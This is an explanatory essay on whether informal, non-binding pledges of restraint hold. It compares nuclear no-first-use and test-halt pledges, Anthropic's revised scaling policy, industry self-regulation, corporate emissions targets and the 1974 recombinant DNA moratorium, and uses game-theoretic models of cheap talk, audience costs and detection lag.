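# Do informal statements of restraint by states and AI labs actually hold?

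## What is an informal statement of restraint, and when has one held?

In 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its State Council Information Office repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, and China has never used a nuclear weapon in war. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, promised in September 2023 to pause work on new models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that dropped the promise in its original form.

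Each of these is a statement of restraint, a public declaration by a state or company that it will not develop, test, deploy or use a capability, or will do so only under stated conditions. Both are non-binding, meaning that the people China and Anthropic made the promises to cannot enforce them in court. Diplomats tend to call such promises "political" and companies tend to call them "voluntary".

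A statement of restraint usually lacks the legal force and formal procedures of a treaty, statute or contract, though a declaration can acquire legal effect in some circumstances. A treaty binds the states that consent to it under international law, and many treaties come with inspectors and a procedure for withdrawal. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether they agreed to it or not, and a contract lets one party sue the other. The same promise sometimes moves from one form to another. President George W. Bush at first meant to cut US nuclear forces without a treaty and put the cuts into one only after Russia insisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalog for the US Congress. California and New York have passed laws that require leading AI developers to publish the kind of policy that Anthropic had first adopted by choice.

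The declaration also has to be public. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employees said in conversations in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world. People still argue about whether it had promised anything, largely because most of the evidence is private.

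Promises differ in what they restrain. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 but kept building them. China's no-first-use promise limits how it uses nuclear weapons, not whether it develops them. In the same white paper, China also promised never to join a nuclear arms race in spending, quantity or scale, which concerns the pace of its buildup. Anthropic's 2023 promise covered both development and deployment. Some of these activities are easier for outsiders to detect than others. Distant seismometers can pick up a test explosion, but no comparable instrument can detect a company training an AI model in its data center.

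The conditions attached to these statements also vary. China's promise is unilateral and, as worded, unconditional. In the 1958 test halt, each side's restraint depended on the others'. In January 2016, North Korea promised not to use nuclear weapons first as long as hostile forces did not encroach on its sovereignty, and it alone decides what counts as encroachment. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, a country-by-country survey, reports that North Korea routinely threatens to use the weapons anyway.

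On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), which Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a committee of each board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these procedures requires the companies to give up a specific capability, so the accord is only weakly a statement of restraint.

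### How AI companies word their promises

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Several developers of these models publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its publication.

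The original RSP centered on an if-then rule, which Anthropic (2026) illustrated with biology. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and use to run the model). The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. Under a pause commitment, a company that does not have the required safeguards ready stops training or deploying until they are in place.

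Such a rule works only if people can tell whether its condition has been met, and Anthropic found this harder than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. Outsiders trying to judge whether it kept its word face the same uncertainty with much less information.

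### Seven outcomes

The same seven outcomes can describe what became of a promise by a state or by a company.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | The maker could have broken the pledge, had a strong motive to, and gave something up by holding to it. |
| Kept without being tested | The maker held to the pledge but lacked either the ability or a strong motive to break it. |
| Openly revised | The maker announced the weakening, in words that name it, before acting on it. |
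| Quietly revised | The maker weakened the pledge without announcement, or announced a change in words that do not mention the weakening. |
| Openly broken | The maker did what it had forsworn while the pledge still stood, and did not hide it. |
| Secretly broken | The maker did what it had forsworn while the pledge still stood, and hid it. |
| Cannot be determined | The available evidence fits more than one of the other outcomes. |

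A pledge is tested if its maker had both the ability and a strong motive to break it. Only a tested pledge can require a sacrifice to keep, and without that sacrifice it doesn't make much sense to say that the promise itself held. A pledge can also have one outcome and then another, for instance if its maker keeps it untested for a decade and then revises it.

An unbroken pledge is weak evidence that it restrained its maker, who may never have wanted the capability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *'No First Use' and Nuclear Weapons* argued in 2018 that China could keep its no-first-use pledge partly because it had invested so heavily in conventional forces that it was unlikely to need nuclear escalation. If that is right, China might have behaved the same way without the pledge.

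The maker may also have lacked the means to break its statement. When a safety framework requires strict safeguards for some future level of ability, the company has to do very little until a model reaches that level. Even years of perfect compliance before then are almost no evidence of what the company will do afterwards.

Finally, the breach may have gone undetected. This possibility matters more for some pledges than for others. Decades without a detected atmospheric nuclear explosion are good evidence that nobody set one off, but work at a secret laboratory is much harder to rule out, even after decades without a leak.

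### Promises about the use of nuclear weapons

No-first-use pledges are an extreme case of the problem, because what they forbid could happen only in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no diplomatic arrangement can verify or enforce such a pledge, and a state that makes one is still physically able to strike first.

In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the United Nations that Moscow "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. NATO leaders did not believe him. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, pointed to the new Soviet SS-20 missiles, each with several warheads. Germany later obtained military records of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. In 1999 a French diplomat, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that these records proved "beyond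 doubt" that Soviet plans called for using nuclear and chemical weapons in Germany from the start of a war, even if NATO used only conventional weapons. Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* more cautiously says the East German documents show that the Soviet military kept and rehearsed the option of a pre-emptive strike.

Brezhnev had promised not to use the weapons, and the Soviet Union never did, so on a strict reading it kept the pledge, though the pledge was never tested. General staffs also plan for many things that their governments never order. Still, the army was rehearsing the act that the pledge ruled out, in the situation for which the pledge existed, so relying on the pledge would have been a mistake.

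China has done more to make its promise not to use nuclear weapons first believable. For decades it kept warheads and missiles in separate units, so preparations for a surprise attack would have been fairly easy to detect. Its small arsenal also made the promise more believable. Mount (2024) cites a former Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, who argued that China could not abandon no first use without greatly expanding its forces.

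China is now expanding its nuclear forces. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports US estimates that China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, may have 1,000 by 2030, and has put missiles into about 100 silos in its new northwestern fields. American officials believe that many of the new weapons will be ready to launch on warning of an incoming attack. Launching on warning is meant as retaliation, since the other side has already fired. But forces that can launch within minutes can also launch first, and observers can no longer count on seeing the preparations.

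Beijing answers that its policy has not changed since 1964. The white paper even calls the no-first-use commitment itself "the most practical measure of transparency", which treats the promise as evidence that it will be kept. Zhao (2026) writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American strategists tend to expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, and that both sides habitually read the other's defensive steps as aggressive. China has not yet faced defeat in a war with the United States, so its pledge counts as kept but untested. The physical evidence that used to support the pledge is getting weaker.

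India's no-first-use pledge is less clear. Its 2003 doctrine keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack, an exception official statements usually omit. In 2010 its national security adviser described the policy as no first use "against non-nuclear weapon states", which is a much narrower promise.

Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how rivals received the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They found that an adversary believes such a pledge only if relations are already fairly friendly or the pledging state's military is unable to strike first. Both conditions are rare, and a pledge adds little when either holds. The finding concerns whether rivals believe a pledge, and a pledge they distrust may still be sincere. It weakens the case for an American pledge, which advocates hope would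 calm Russia and China in a crisis. Washington has considered one several times but never adopted it. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning guidance that gives limited nuclear strikes a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

A negative security assurance is a narrower promise by a nuclear-armed state not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes gave such assurances in 1995. *Negative security assurances*, a fact sheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, compares them. China's assurance has no exceptions, while the other four states make an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear power.

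Exceptions like these let the state that gave the assurance decide whether it applies. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but Russia could say that Ukraine fights in association with states that do. The current American assurance covers only states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, and the United States could say that Iran does not. The United States, France and Britain prefer unilateral declarations because they can revise them when doctrine changes, according to the Lowy Institute's *The nuclear pledge that costs nothing*, while China and Pakistan want a binding treaty.

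### Revision, breach and reliance

A state or lab that announces a change to its statement of restraint before acting on it gives others time to respond. Rivals can adjust their plans, employees can resign, and legislators can decide that a voluntary promise was not enough. If the state or lab breaks its statement without warning, they lose that time, and if it does so secretly, they keep acting on a belief it knows is false.

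The line between open and quiet revision can be hard to draw. Russia gave up Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge in a new military doctrine in 1993, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a formal abandonment. According to the Arms Control Association, the doctrine ruled out first use against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not address first use against states with nuclear weapons. If Russia dropped the pledge only by leaving it out, readers had to notice the omission, which is closer to a quiet revision.

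Anthropic made its February 2026 change publicly and explained that one developer might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone and that governments had moved slowly. It had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. Version 2 contained an escape clause under which Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Zvi, who is sharply critical of the new version, still thanks the company for saying in advance that it would not keep the old promises.

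Many people still felt deceived, because they had relied on more than the policy's exact wording. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic whom Zvi quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had dismissed a skeptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not guaranteeing that they would stay the same. His explanation is consistent with his words, but it is not much comfort to someone who took a job at Anthropic, or stopped criticizing it, on the understanding that the conditions would stay. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account for breaking its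 promise.

Anthropic also rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which the most demanding safeguards would have applied. That was more honest than crossing those levels silently, but it meant that the promise to pause was gone before its hardest test. A company that always revises its commitments before they apply will never be caught breaking them.

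## Why would anyone keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

Suppose two AI companies announce that they will hold back from some dangerous line of work. One means it, and the other plans to go ahead quietly while its rival slows down. Both have reason to make the same announcement, so it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is free to do anything afterwards.

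Cheap talk can still be useful when people want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so if one points to the left, the other has good reason to believe it. Cheap talk is less credible when the speaker would gain from deceiving the listener. A Soviet government that planned a nuclear first strike would have wanted NATO to relax at least as much as a peaceful one would, so NATO could learn little from Brezhnev's pledge alone.

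### Making words costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a statement believable. One is to sink costs, which means spending money up front that cannot be recovered, for instance by mobilizing troops. A leader who did not care about the dispute would not spend it. The other is to tie one's hands, which means speaking in a way that makes it painful to back down later. In Fearon's model, tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs, because a leader who has made retreat painful sometimes ends up fighting, but leaders still do better on average this way.

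Fearon was mainly concerned with showing resolve. Showing restraint is harder in one respect, because a state that destroys half its missiles has certainly given something up, but has also made itself easier to attack. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, draws on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd to describe the narrow range in which such a signal works. The sender must give up enough that an aggressive state would refuse to do the same, but not so much that it is defenseless if the other side turns out to be aggressive. Knopf also found that scholars had studied promises of this kind far less than threats. He knew of only one earlier study that used evidence to estimate whether the assurances given to non-nuclear states work.

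Leaders and companies usually bind themselves by creating audience costs, the penalties that voters, staff, customers or allies impose for breaking a public promise. These costs are hard to observe in the historical record because leaders who expect a severe penalty for abandoning a statement tend not to make it, so severe penalties rarely happen.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether the public punishes a president for breaking a threat. Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbor. Some then read that the US president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to use force and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both stories, so the 16-percentage-point gap in approval had to come from the broken threat. Tomz also varied the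 invader's type of government, motive and power, and whether American interests were at stake. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew as the president escalated further before backing down. Of those who disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

Unlike a threat, though, a statement of restraint is a promise not to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and randomly assigned them to six versions of the invasion story. In some versions, the president promised to stay out of the war but later sent troops. In others, the president backed out of a threat or broke a promise but cited new information about American interests, and military experts agreed.

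| What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% | not asked |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, then used it | 53% | not asked |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

A president who threatened force and then stayed out faced a 22-point penalty, compared with one who stayed out all along. The penalty was only 12 points for a president who promised restraint and then used force, compared with one who had threatened force and used it. When the president cited new information, the 12-point penalty shrank to 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

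Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", or may assume that a president who changes course toward war must have learned something new. Their respondents were reacting to a hypothetical president, and were younger and more educated than the country as a whole. Staff and customers might judge a company more harshly, since some of them have taken jobs or signed contracts because of its promises. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone relying on audience costs to enforce restraint, because almost every company that drops a safety promise will be able to point to new information, which will often be real.

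Evidence from disputes between states is somewhat more encouraging, though it concerns threats rather than promises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) fits a model to the historical record and estimates how higher audience costs would change each country's behavior toward every other country. In 78% of these pairings, the country would stand firm more often.

### Why leave a promise informal?

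Governments often choose informal agreements, even if public and solemn commitments would bind them more tightly. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that they usually want the looseness. Informal agreements are quick, because no legislature has to ratify them. They are flexible, so negotiators don't have to foresee every contingency and can amend the deal when circumstances change. They also attract less attention, so a ministry can settle a matter with its foreign counterpart without a public fight or much interference from other agencies, and the deal sets less of a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement.

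An agreement that is easy to amend is also easy to abandon. A ratification debate shows how much support a commitment has at home and brings together officials and private groups who will later defend it, so a government that skips the debate loses those defenders.

Lipson doubts that the legal label matters much in itself. No court can compel a great power to honor a treaty, so treaties too survive only as long as each party prefers keeping them to breaking them. In his account, a treaty mainly gives a state more to lose, because the state has publicly staked its reputation on keeping it. Whether that is enough to prevent cheating depends on the immediate gain from cheating, the value of the future cooperation at risk, how heavily the state discounts that value, and how much the particular breach would damage its reputation.

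A reputation for keeping promises is worth little to a state that doesn't expect to need anyone's trust again. Lipson found that nineteenth-century governments that had defaulted on foreign debts tended to settle them when they were thinking of borrowing again. Breaking a promise also does less damage if nobody sees it, or if the terms were vague enough to excuse it. The United States and Israel have had informal understandings about intelligence since 1951, but each has continued to spy on the other to some extent, so it is hard to say which acts of spying would break those understandings.

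Lipson also argues that alliances are weakest in war, which is what states make them for, because that is when states care most about the present and least about their future reputation. A company that promises to pause if its models become dangerous may face the same problem, since the models that trigger the pause are also likely to be the most valuable it has built.

### When restraint pays

In a simple model of this reasoning, two rivals decide in each period, such as a month, whether to restrain themselves or race. Each receives R per period while both restrain and P while both race. A rival that cheats by racing while the other restrains receives T. The payoffs rank T > R > P, so each is tempted to cheat, but both would rather restrain together than race together.

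A payoff one period away is worth δ times its value today, where δ is between 0 and 1. If one side breaks the promise, the other finds out and responds k periods later, where k is the detection lag. After that, both race forever.

A rival that always restrains collects R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheater collects T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^k/(1 − δ).

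Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction's numerator is what a cheater gains in each period before the other side responds, and its denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the other side responds. A bigger temptation raises the fraction, and a longer lag lowers δ^k.

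If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint is the better choice as long as the lag is six periods or less. Permanent restraint is worth 30, compared with about 28.7 for cheating with a six-period lag and about 30.9 with a seven-period lag.

If the prize for cheating grows to T = 9 and everything else stays the same, the fraction rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Restraint then survives a lag of only two periods, because 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 is about 0.73. A monitoring system with a lag of three to six periods was good enough for the smaller prize but would fail here, even though neither rival has become less honest. Impatience also shortens the lag that restraint can survive. With the original payoffs, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the longest tolerable lag from six periods to three. A company that might run out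 of money next year effectively has a low δ, whatever its founders believe.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each rival expects the other to race, each does best by racing too, and both can keep racing indefinitely. Even a declaration that requires no sacrifice can help here, because it gives both sides a reason to expect restraint and a shared idea of what would count as a breach. If the condition isn't met, a declaration can't make restraint hold.

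Another assumption in the model is that the cheater's payoff drops all the way to P once the other side responds. Cheating may instead bring a lasting lead. If the cheater's payoff after the response is W, then W replaces P in the condition. In the first example, W = 2 cuts the longest tolerable lag from six periods to three. With W = 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint, the fraction becomes 1. Every positive power of 0.9 is less than 1, so cheating is the better choice even if the other side catches it after a single period.

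The threat to race in return doesn't deter cheating if the cheater can win before anyone responds. Nuclear testing was mostly not like this, since a state that broke a test halt gained some data and its rival could resume testing too. But an AI company may think that the first lab to build AI that speeds up AI research will stay ahead for good. If it believes this, even wrongly, the threat of retaliation won't hold it back.

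### Promises that ask for very little

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, were much more optimistic about compliance. They observed that states keep most of their international agreements although hardly anyone enforces them. They argued that states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or social and economic conditions change unexpectedly, and that the remedy is help and discussion rather than punishment.

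George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but disagreed with what the others inferred from it. In a 1996 article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006), they argue that most agreements require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They call the size of the required change the depth of an agreement. In their account, compliance is high because states that cannot or will not punish cheating avoid deep agreements and sign shallow ones, which they then keep.

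In one model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the penalty for cheating is two periods of renewed trade war. Deeper cuts need longer penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, even the threat of a permanent trade war can support a cut of only about 37%.

Several of their examples come from Cold War arms control. When the superpowers signed treaties to keep weapons out of outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, neither had cost-effective plans for major weapons there. Neither had the technology or the budget for a large missile defense system when they agreed to limit such systems in 1972. The SALT II agreement cut the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Under the seven outcomes, pledges like these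 count as kept but untested.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom acknowledge some of the argument's limits. The treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts with little enforcement, although the Soviet political system was changing so much by then that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without them. They also grant that a shallow treaty can be worth having for the reassurance it gives. And a promise can become deeper over time. The missile-defense limits constrained the United States little in 1972 but more as the technology improved, and pressure on the treaty grew as a result. Likewise, an AI company's promise of strict safeguards for future models becomes deeper once those models arrive.

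In one of their cases, international rules from 1954 to 1978 limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran to many times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks, which keep ballast water away from the oil. The tanks were expensive, but almost every owner who had to install them did so. Inspectors in port could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Chayes and Chayes would stress that the new rule made violations visible. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that visibility would have achieved little if ports couldn't detain the ships.

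### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Researchers have few treaties to study, and each has its own history. They have far more companies, and can compare those that made a voluntary promise with similar ones that did not.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes like this one only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe or untrustworthy.

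*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the program members signed up to, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not how far to cut pollution, so each company set its own targets. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

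Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two problems that economists would expect in such a program. Companies with something to hide may join to improve their reputation (adverse selection), and members may skip the expensive work because nobody is checking (moral hazard). Other scholars expected the program to work anyway because they thought embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good methods would change how members behaved.

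To find out, King and Lenox followed 3,606 US chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the data did not depend on the program. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as dirty. They compared companies inside the program (130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996) with companies outside it.

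Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier, larger, better known or in a dirtier branch of the industry. The study found no evidence that members cut their pollution faster than non-members.

The comparison of toxic releases doesn't cover accident preparedness or worker safety, which were also part of the program. If members taught their suppliers and customers better methods, as the codes asked, non-members would have improved too, and the comparison would miss that benefit. But pollution was a central reason for the public's distrust, and after several years in the program, members had made no more progress on it than non-members. The industry as a whole did get cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

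In Responsible Care, companies with worse records had more use for the promise, because it made them look like everyone else. This is the opposite of the selection problem in arms treaties, where Downs, Rocke and Barsoom worried that states promise what they were going to do anyway, which makes a promise look more effective than it is. An outsider can't infer good conduct from a signature in either case.

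The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the two researchers' work with directly helping the program improve. He thinks effective programs have impartial checks on compliance and draw on outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

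### Self-regulation with inspectors nearby

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how much outside pressure matters, using data from US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, companies that find and report their own violations can receive lower penalties, and a facility that uses the policy is in effect committing to police itself. They asked which facilities then complied better with the law.

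Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company that signs to escape punishment has what it wanted as soon as it signs. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

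Regulators don't choose whom to inspect at random, so the study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from other differences between facilities. Even so, its results fit well with those from Responsible Care. Voluntary commitments did some good where a regulator with legal powers was already watching, and they did least among the companies whose behavior most needed to change. All these facilities were also subject to a law. AI companies have often made promises where no law yet set a standard, so they had no such inspectors.

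### What became of corporate emissions targets for 2020

Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. These were promises to reduce something, not to forgo it, but they were voluntary, and because they were public and had a deadline, researchers can count the outcomes. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) does this.

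Of 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020, 88 (8%) missed their targets and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them. The other 633 (61%) reported success, though some may have succeeded because the pandemic cut emissions that year.

Companies often seem to have avoided accounting for their targets by no longer mentioning them. In all, 320 stopped reporting on their target, more than three times as many as reported missing it. Some of the 320 may have replaced their target with a different one without saying so, and others may have been heading for failure, so their outcomes can't be determined without more evidence.

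Companies hardly suffered for admitting failure. The press covered only three of the 88 that did so, and the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Coverage and ratings had improved when the same group of companies first announced their targets. The companies therefore gained from making the promise and lost almost nothing by breaking it, which is close to the definition of cheap talk. Audience costs require an audience that remembers the promise when the deadline comes, and almost nobody remembered these promises.

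### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists made a more successful promise in 1974. They had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating dangerous bacteria by accident. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. These were experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumors, into bacteria.

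The moratorium had no legal force, and the signatories had no power over laboratories in other countries, but no breach is known. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American work, turned this approach into guidelines that its grantees had to follow.

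The biologists could have done the experiments, and some badly wanted to, since being first in a new field makes careers. Some of the signatories were giving up work of their own. As far as anyone can tell, they kept the pledge anyway. The sacrifice was modest, though, because they were only putting off a few types of experiment for some months.

Nearly every factor in the model favored restraint. The community was small, and a scientist who did a forbidden experiment could get credit only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach. Scientists reviewed each other's papers and grant applications, so they could punish a cheater for years. Many of them also feared that legislators would step in if they did not restrain themselves. There was little money at stake yet. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

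Competition had increased by early 1977 as laboratories raced to clone the insulin gene. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood its status, and they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of it months later from a report in *Science*.

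## Did the nuclear powers keep their voluntary limits on tests and warheads?

The nuclear powers have gone without test explosions for decades and have withdrawn thousands of warheads. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who largely trusted one another, they did this while each suspected the others of cheating, sometimes with good reason.

### The test halt of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would hold no more if the United States and Britain also stopped. Both went ahead with tests planned for that spring, so the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made much the same offer.

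The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried to finish their tests before the talks, and set off 116 devices in 1958, far more than in any earlier year. The Soviet Union exploded two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold back for the time being. All three countries then stopped testing.

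Stopping tests was a sacrifice for both sides. American laboratories wanted to test lighter warheads for the new missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had conducted fewer than half as many tests as the United States, wanted to catch up. Each side also had to worry that the other would cheat, because American scientists calculated in 1959 that an explosion in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less than usual.

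On December 29, 1959, with the Geneva talks stuck on inspections, Eisenhower announced that the American pledge not to test would lapse at the end of the year. The United States now considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would give notice before it did. It did not resume testing for another 20 months.

The United States ran some secret experiments during that time. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, set off dozens of small charges that made bomb material fission very briefly, each releasing less nuclear energy than half a pound of TNT. The government had decided that these were not weapons tests, and Los Alamos did not describe them publicly until 1987. The experiments would have broken the stricter standard that the nuclear powers accepted in the 1990s.

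The Soviet government promised in August 1959 not to test again unless the Western powers did. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists to prepare for new tests that autumn, and dismissed an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. On August 30, during the Berlin crisis, the government announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first device on September 1. More than 50 others followed in just over two months, including a 50-megaton bomb that is still the largest human-made explosion.

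The Soviet government blamed the West's military buildup and pointed to French testing. France, a NATO member, had never joined the halt and had set off four devices since February 1960, so Moscow could say that a Western power had already broken the condition. But Moscow had kept holding back for 18 months after the first French test, which suggests that the French tests were more of an excuse than a reason.

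Under a strict reading of the seven outcomes, the Soviet Union openly revised its pledge, because it announced the change before acting. In practice, this was very close to an open breach. A test series of that size takes months to prepare, and two days' notice gave the United States no time to respond. The United States had kept its own pledge despite the disadvantages until Eisenhower openly revised it.

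President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, answered the Soviet tests with an offer to ban tests in the atmosphere, which Khrushchev refused. Kennedy then ordered underground tests, and the first took place on September 15. The Americans did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962, because they had none ready. The United States had detected the Soviet tests immediately, so nearly all of the delay came from preparing a response. In 1963, the two countries and Britain agreed to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Having learned from the earlier delay, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States stay ready to resume testing.

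### The test halts since 1990

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes stopped testing one after another at the end of the Cold War.

| State | Last acknowledged nuclear test | How it came to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | October 24, 1990 | Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in October 1991, and Russia extended it. |
| Britain | November 26, 1991 | It tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped it too. |
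| United States | September 23, 1992 | Congress legislated a nine-month halt, which President Bill Clinton extended. |
| France | January 27, 1996 | It halted in 1992, resumed in 1995 and then stopped for good. |
| China | July 29, 1996 | It announced a halt starting the next day. |

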